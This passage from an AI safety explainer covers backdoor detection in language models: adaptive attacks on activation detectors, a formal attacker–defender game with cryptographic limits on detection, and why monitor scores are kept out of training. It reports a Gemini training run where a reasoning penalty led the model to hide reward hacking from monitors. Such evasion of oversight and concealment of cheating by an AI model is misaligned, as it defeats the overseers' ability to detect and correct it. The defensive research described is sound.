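Functional attribution doesn't use activations, so it makes sense that it can detect backdoors designed to fool activation detectors. If, as the researchers claim, a backdoor has to avoid the parameters that matter most for ordinary answers, an attacker who tried to hide from functional attribution would risk making the model visibly worse. But the backdoors in these tests weren't designed to evade functional attribution, so detecting them is only weak evidence that it would catch an attacker who targets it.

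Functional attribution is also so slow that its developers suggest using it only on inputs that an activation detector has already flagged. Used this way, it would never check a backdoor input that evades the activation detector. An operator could also run it on a random 1% of unflagged inputs, but an attacker who used a trigger only once would still have a 99% chance of avoiding the check.

Activation-matched finetuning compares a suspect model with a clean one trained to imitate it. Haselhorst and colleagues tested it against an adversary who knows the method and controls the suspect model's training data, objective and optimization. The adversary knows everything except which benign prompts the defender will use for the comparison and the random seed for the defender's finetuning. It trains the model to keep the backdoor and to look normal to the detector.

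The researchers found that this attack couldn't suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. That is encouraging because the attacker knew almost everything except the prompts and the seed, which a defender can easily replace for each audit. However, the researchers designed the attack against their own method, and they describe it as a natural one to try, not the strongest possible.

A weakened backdoor can still be dangerous. If it worked only 20% of the time but an attacker could try the trigger ten times, it would have about an 89% chance of working at least once, assuming independent attempts. The lost reliability would matter much more to an attacker who needed the backdoor to work the first time.

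### The attacker and defender as a formal game

Experiments can show that particular attacks fail, but not that every attack would. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) therefore defined a mathematical game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* and asked when a defender can win it against any attacker. The "models" in the game are functions that output 0 or 1, and both sides know which class of functions is allowed.

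1. The attacker chooses an original function, $f$, and a distribution from which inputs come.
2. A trigger, $x^*$, is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function, $f^*$, from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a small share, $\varepsilon$, of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ and a random input or $f^*$ and the trigger, and has to decide which.

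The defender sees the input, the function's output on it and a complete description of the function. The defender also knows $\varepsilon$ and can draw random inputs and see the function's outputs on them. But the defender never sees the other function for comparison, and the attacker knows the defender's method in advance.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose $f$ before seeing it. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already had an odd exception at the trigger, and create the "backdoored" version by moving that exception elsewhere. The two functions would then look equally strange, so the defender could only guess. Real attackers choose their own triggers, so in this respect the defender's task is easier in the game than in practice. But a random trigger also looks like any other input, which makes the task harder because the defender can't flag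 it just for being a strange string.

In this game, the defender has to recognize a backdoor's trigger when it arrives as input. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the model will reveal. A monitor that receives the triggered input may therefore detect the trigger even when an auditor without that input can't find the backdoor.

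### When detection is possible in principle

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on $\varepsilon$ and on how flexible the class of functions is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, $d$. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. The highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

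$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)$ is a quantity proportional to $d\,\varepsilon$, up to constant factors. The defender can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

Suppose each function in the class returns 1 for numbers above some cutoff and 0 for the rest, so $d$ is 1. To change the output for one number, the attacker has to move the cutoff past it, which also changes the output for every number in between. Unless the trigger is very close to the cutoff, this breaks the limit on $\varepsilon$.

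At the other extreme, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs and the class contains every possible set of answers to them, so $d$ is 1,000. The attacker can change only the answer to the trigger, which is 0.1% of the inputs. The resulting function is just as ordinary as the original, so the defender has no evidence that it was changed.

In the proof, the defender draws slightly fewer than $m$ examples from other inputs, uses them to predict the function's answer on the suspicious input, and repeats this many times with new examples. If most predictions disagree with the actual answer, the defender raises an alarm. A larger $m$ makes the predictions more accurate, but also makes the examples more likely to include an input the attacker changed. Christiano and colleagues set $m$ to about $1/(5\varepsilon)$, which keeps the chance of including a changed input to at most 20% in each round.

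With enough rounds, the chance of losing is at most about $3d/m$. If $d$ is 100 and the backdoor changes one input in a million, $m$ is about 200,000 and the limit is 0.15%. If the backdoor changes one input in a thousand, $m$ is about 200 and the limit is above 100%, so the method gives no guarantee.

Activation-matched finetuning has a similar logic, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it works. A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of parameters, so for a model with billions of parameters, the guarantee would apply only to backdoors that changed the model's behavior on far fewer than one input in a billion. A backdoor triggered by a topic or a type of user would be active much too often for the guarantee to apply.

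### Why limited computing can rule it out

The voting method can take exponentially long, so it is mostly a proof that detection is possible. The method has a fast version for any class of functions that a computer can efficiently learn from examples. But Christiano and colleagues proved that for general programs of moderate size, no fast method does meaningfully better than guessing. This holds even when the backdoor changes the program's output on only one of the $2^n$ possible inputs, although a defender with unlimited time would almost always win in that case.

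The proof relies on two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They make it possible to build a program whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker can then make a version whose key works on every input except the trigger, and write the opposite answer for the trigger directly into the program. Without the full key, the defender can't tell whether that answer is the original or its opposite.

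The defender might still notice that the program treats one input as a special case. The second assumption, indistinguishability obfuscation, prevents this. It scrambles programs so that no fast method can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behavior. A program with a special case that gives the correct answer behaves just like the original, so no fast method can tell their scrambled versions apart. The defender also can't detect a change from that answer to the wrong one, because they lack the full key.

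This rules out a fast detector that works on every program of this kind, even if it examines all of a model's internals. Detectors could still work on models produced by ordinary training, which nobody has deliberately scrambled. But an attacker who edits the weights directly isn't limited to what training would produce.

Detection can also be very fast when a function is easy to inspect. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, the end of a branch, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to count the tests and raise an alarm if there were too many.

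For example, suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor changes at most one input in $2^{40}$, or about one in a trillion. A leaf reached after 20 or more questions covers at most one input in $2^{20}$. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, so a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching one. Suppose the trigger needs $a$ questions in the original tree and $b$ in the backdoored one. Every input that gives the same answers to all those questions also changes, and those inputs make up at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs. The backdoor can change at most $2^{-40}$ of them, so $a+b$ must be at least 40. Since $a$ is almost certainly below 20, $b$ is almost certainly above 20, and the defender raises an alarm.

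This is close to what ARC hoped mechanistic anomaly detection would do, because the alarm depends on how the function reached its answer and requires no examples of the backdoor. Language models are much harder to inspect than decision trees. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether fast detection is possible for shallow circuits, in which the longest chain of steps grows only slowly with the size of the input. The question matters for language models because they pass each token through a fixed number of layers.

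### Why developers may keep monitor scores out of training

A developer with a good monitor may want to penalize the model during training whenever the monitor raises an alarm. The model can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by misbehaving in a way the monitor doesn't detect.

Suppose that cheating on a task earns a reward of $R_c$, honest work earns $R_h$, and an alarm costs $P$. If the monitor catches a share $q$ of the cheating, cheating pays better on average when

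$$q<\frac{R_c-R_h}{P}$$

If cheating earns a reward of 1, honest work earns 0.6, and the penalty for being flagged is 0.8, cheating earns more on average when the monitor catches it less than 50% of the time. Cheating that the monitor catches 90% of the time earns an average of 0.28, so training favors honest work. But cheating that it catches only 10% of the time earns 0.92, so training will favor it if the model ever produces it. A larger penalty lowers the 50% threshold, but also takes more reward away from honest work with every false alarm.

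Google saw a similar effect in written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

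Anyone who counted only the terms would have concluded that training had fixed much of the problem. If the 26% rise applied to the hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. A careful reader of the reasoning could still have caught most of the hacks, but would have had fewer telltale words to go on.

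The penalty was probably the cause, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar Google run where the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had already warned of this danger in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They found that monitoring written reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only an agent's actions and outputs, so losing this evidence would matter.

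Activations may be harder to disguise than written reasoning. A model can leave a sentence out of its reasoning and still take the same shortcut, but its activations are part of the computation that produces the shortcut, so changing them enough to avoid an alarm might also change the behavior. However, a linear probe measures only one direction among thousands, and a model could represent the same information in a form that the probe misses. The successful attacks on activation monitors suggest that developers shouldn't rely on these monitors to keep working when someone works against them.

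OpenAI aims to monitor its internal agents without giving them an incentive to evade the monitoring. Developers can do the same with activation monitors by keeping alarms out of the reward. They can still use the alarms to find out what went wrong and fix the cause, such as a test that the model can edit.

Suppose a developer retrains a model on each case the detector flags, as Christiano suggested for deceptive models, and repeats this until the alarms stop. The final model may behave well, or it may misbehave in ways the detector misses. A few rounds of retraining put much less pressure on the model to evade the detector than a penalty on every training example does, but they still put some.

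Developers may also want to use probe scores in training, because ordinary rewards can reinforce cheating thousands of times before anyone notices, and a probe takes little enough compute to check every example. Alfano and colleagues are interested in whether the scores could provide a useful training signal, but they consider it an open question how well probes would work against models that deliberately try to evade them, especially after such training.

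A developer who trains a model on one monitor's scores could keep a second monitor out of training and compare how often each raises an alarm. If alarms from the first became rarer but alarms from the second did not, the model would probably have learned to avoid triggering the first. The second monitor would need to use different information from the first. In EleutherAI's tests, Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor gave almost the same pattern of results, so a model that learned to avoid triggering one might well avoid triggering the other too.
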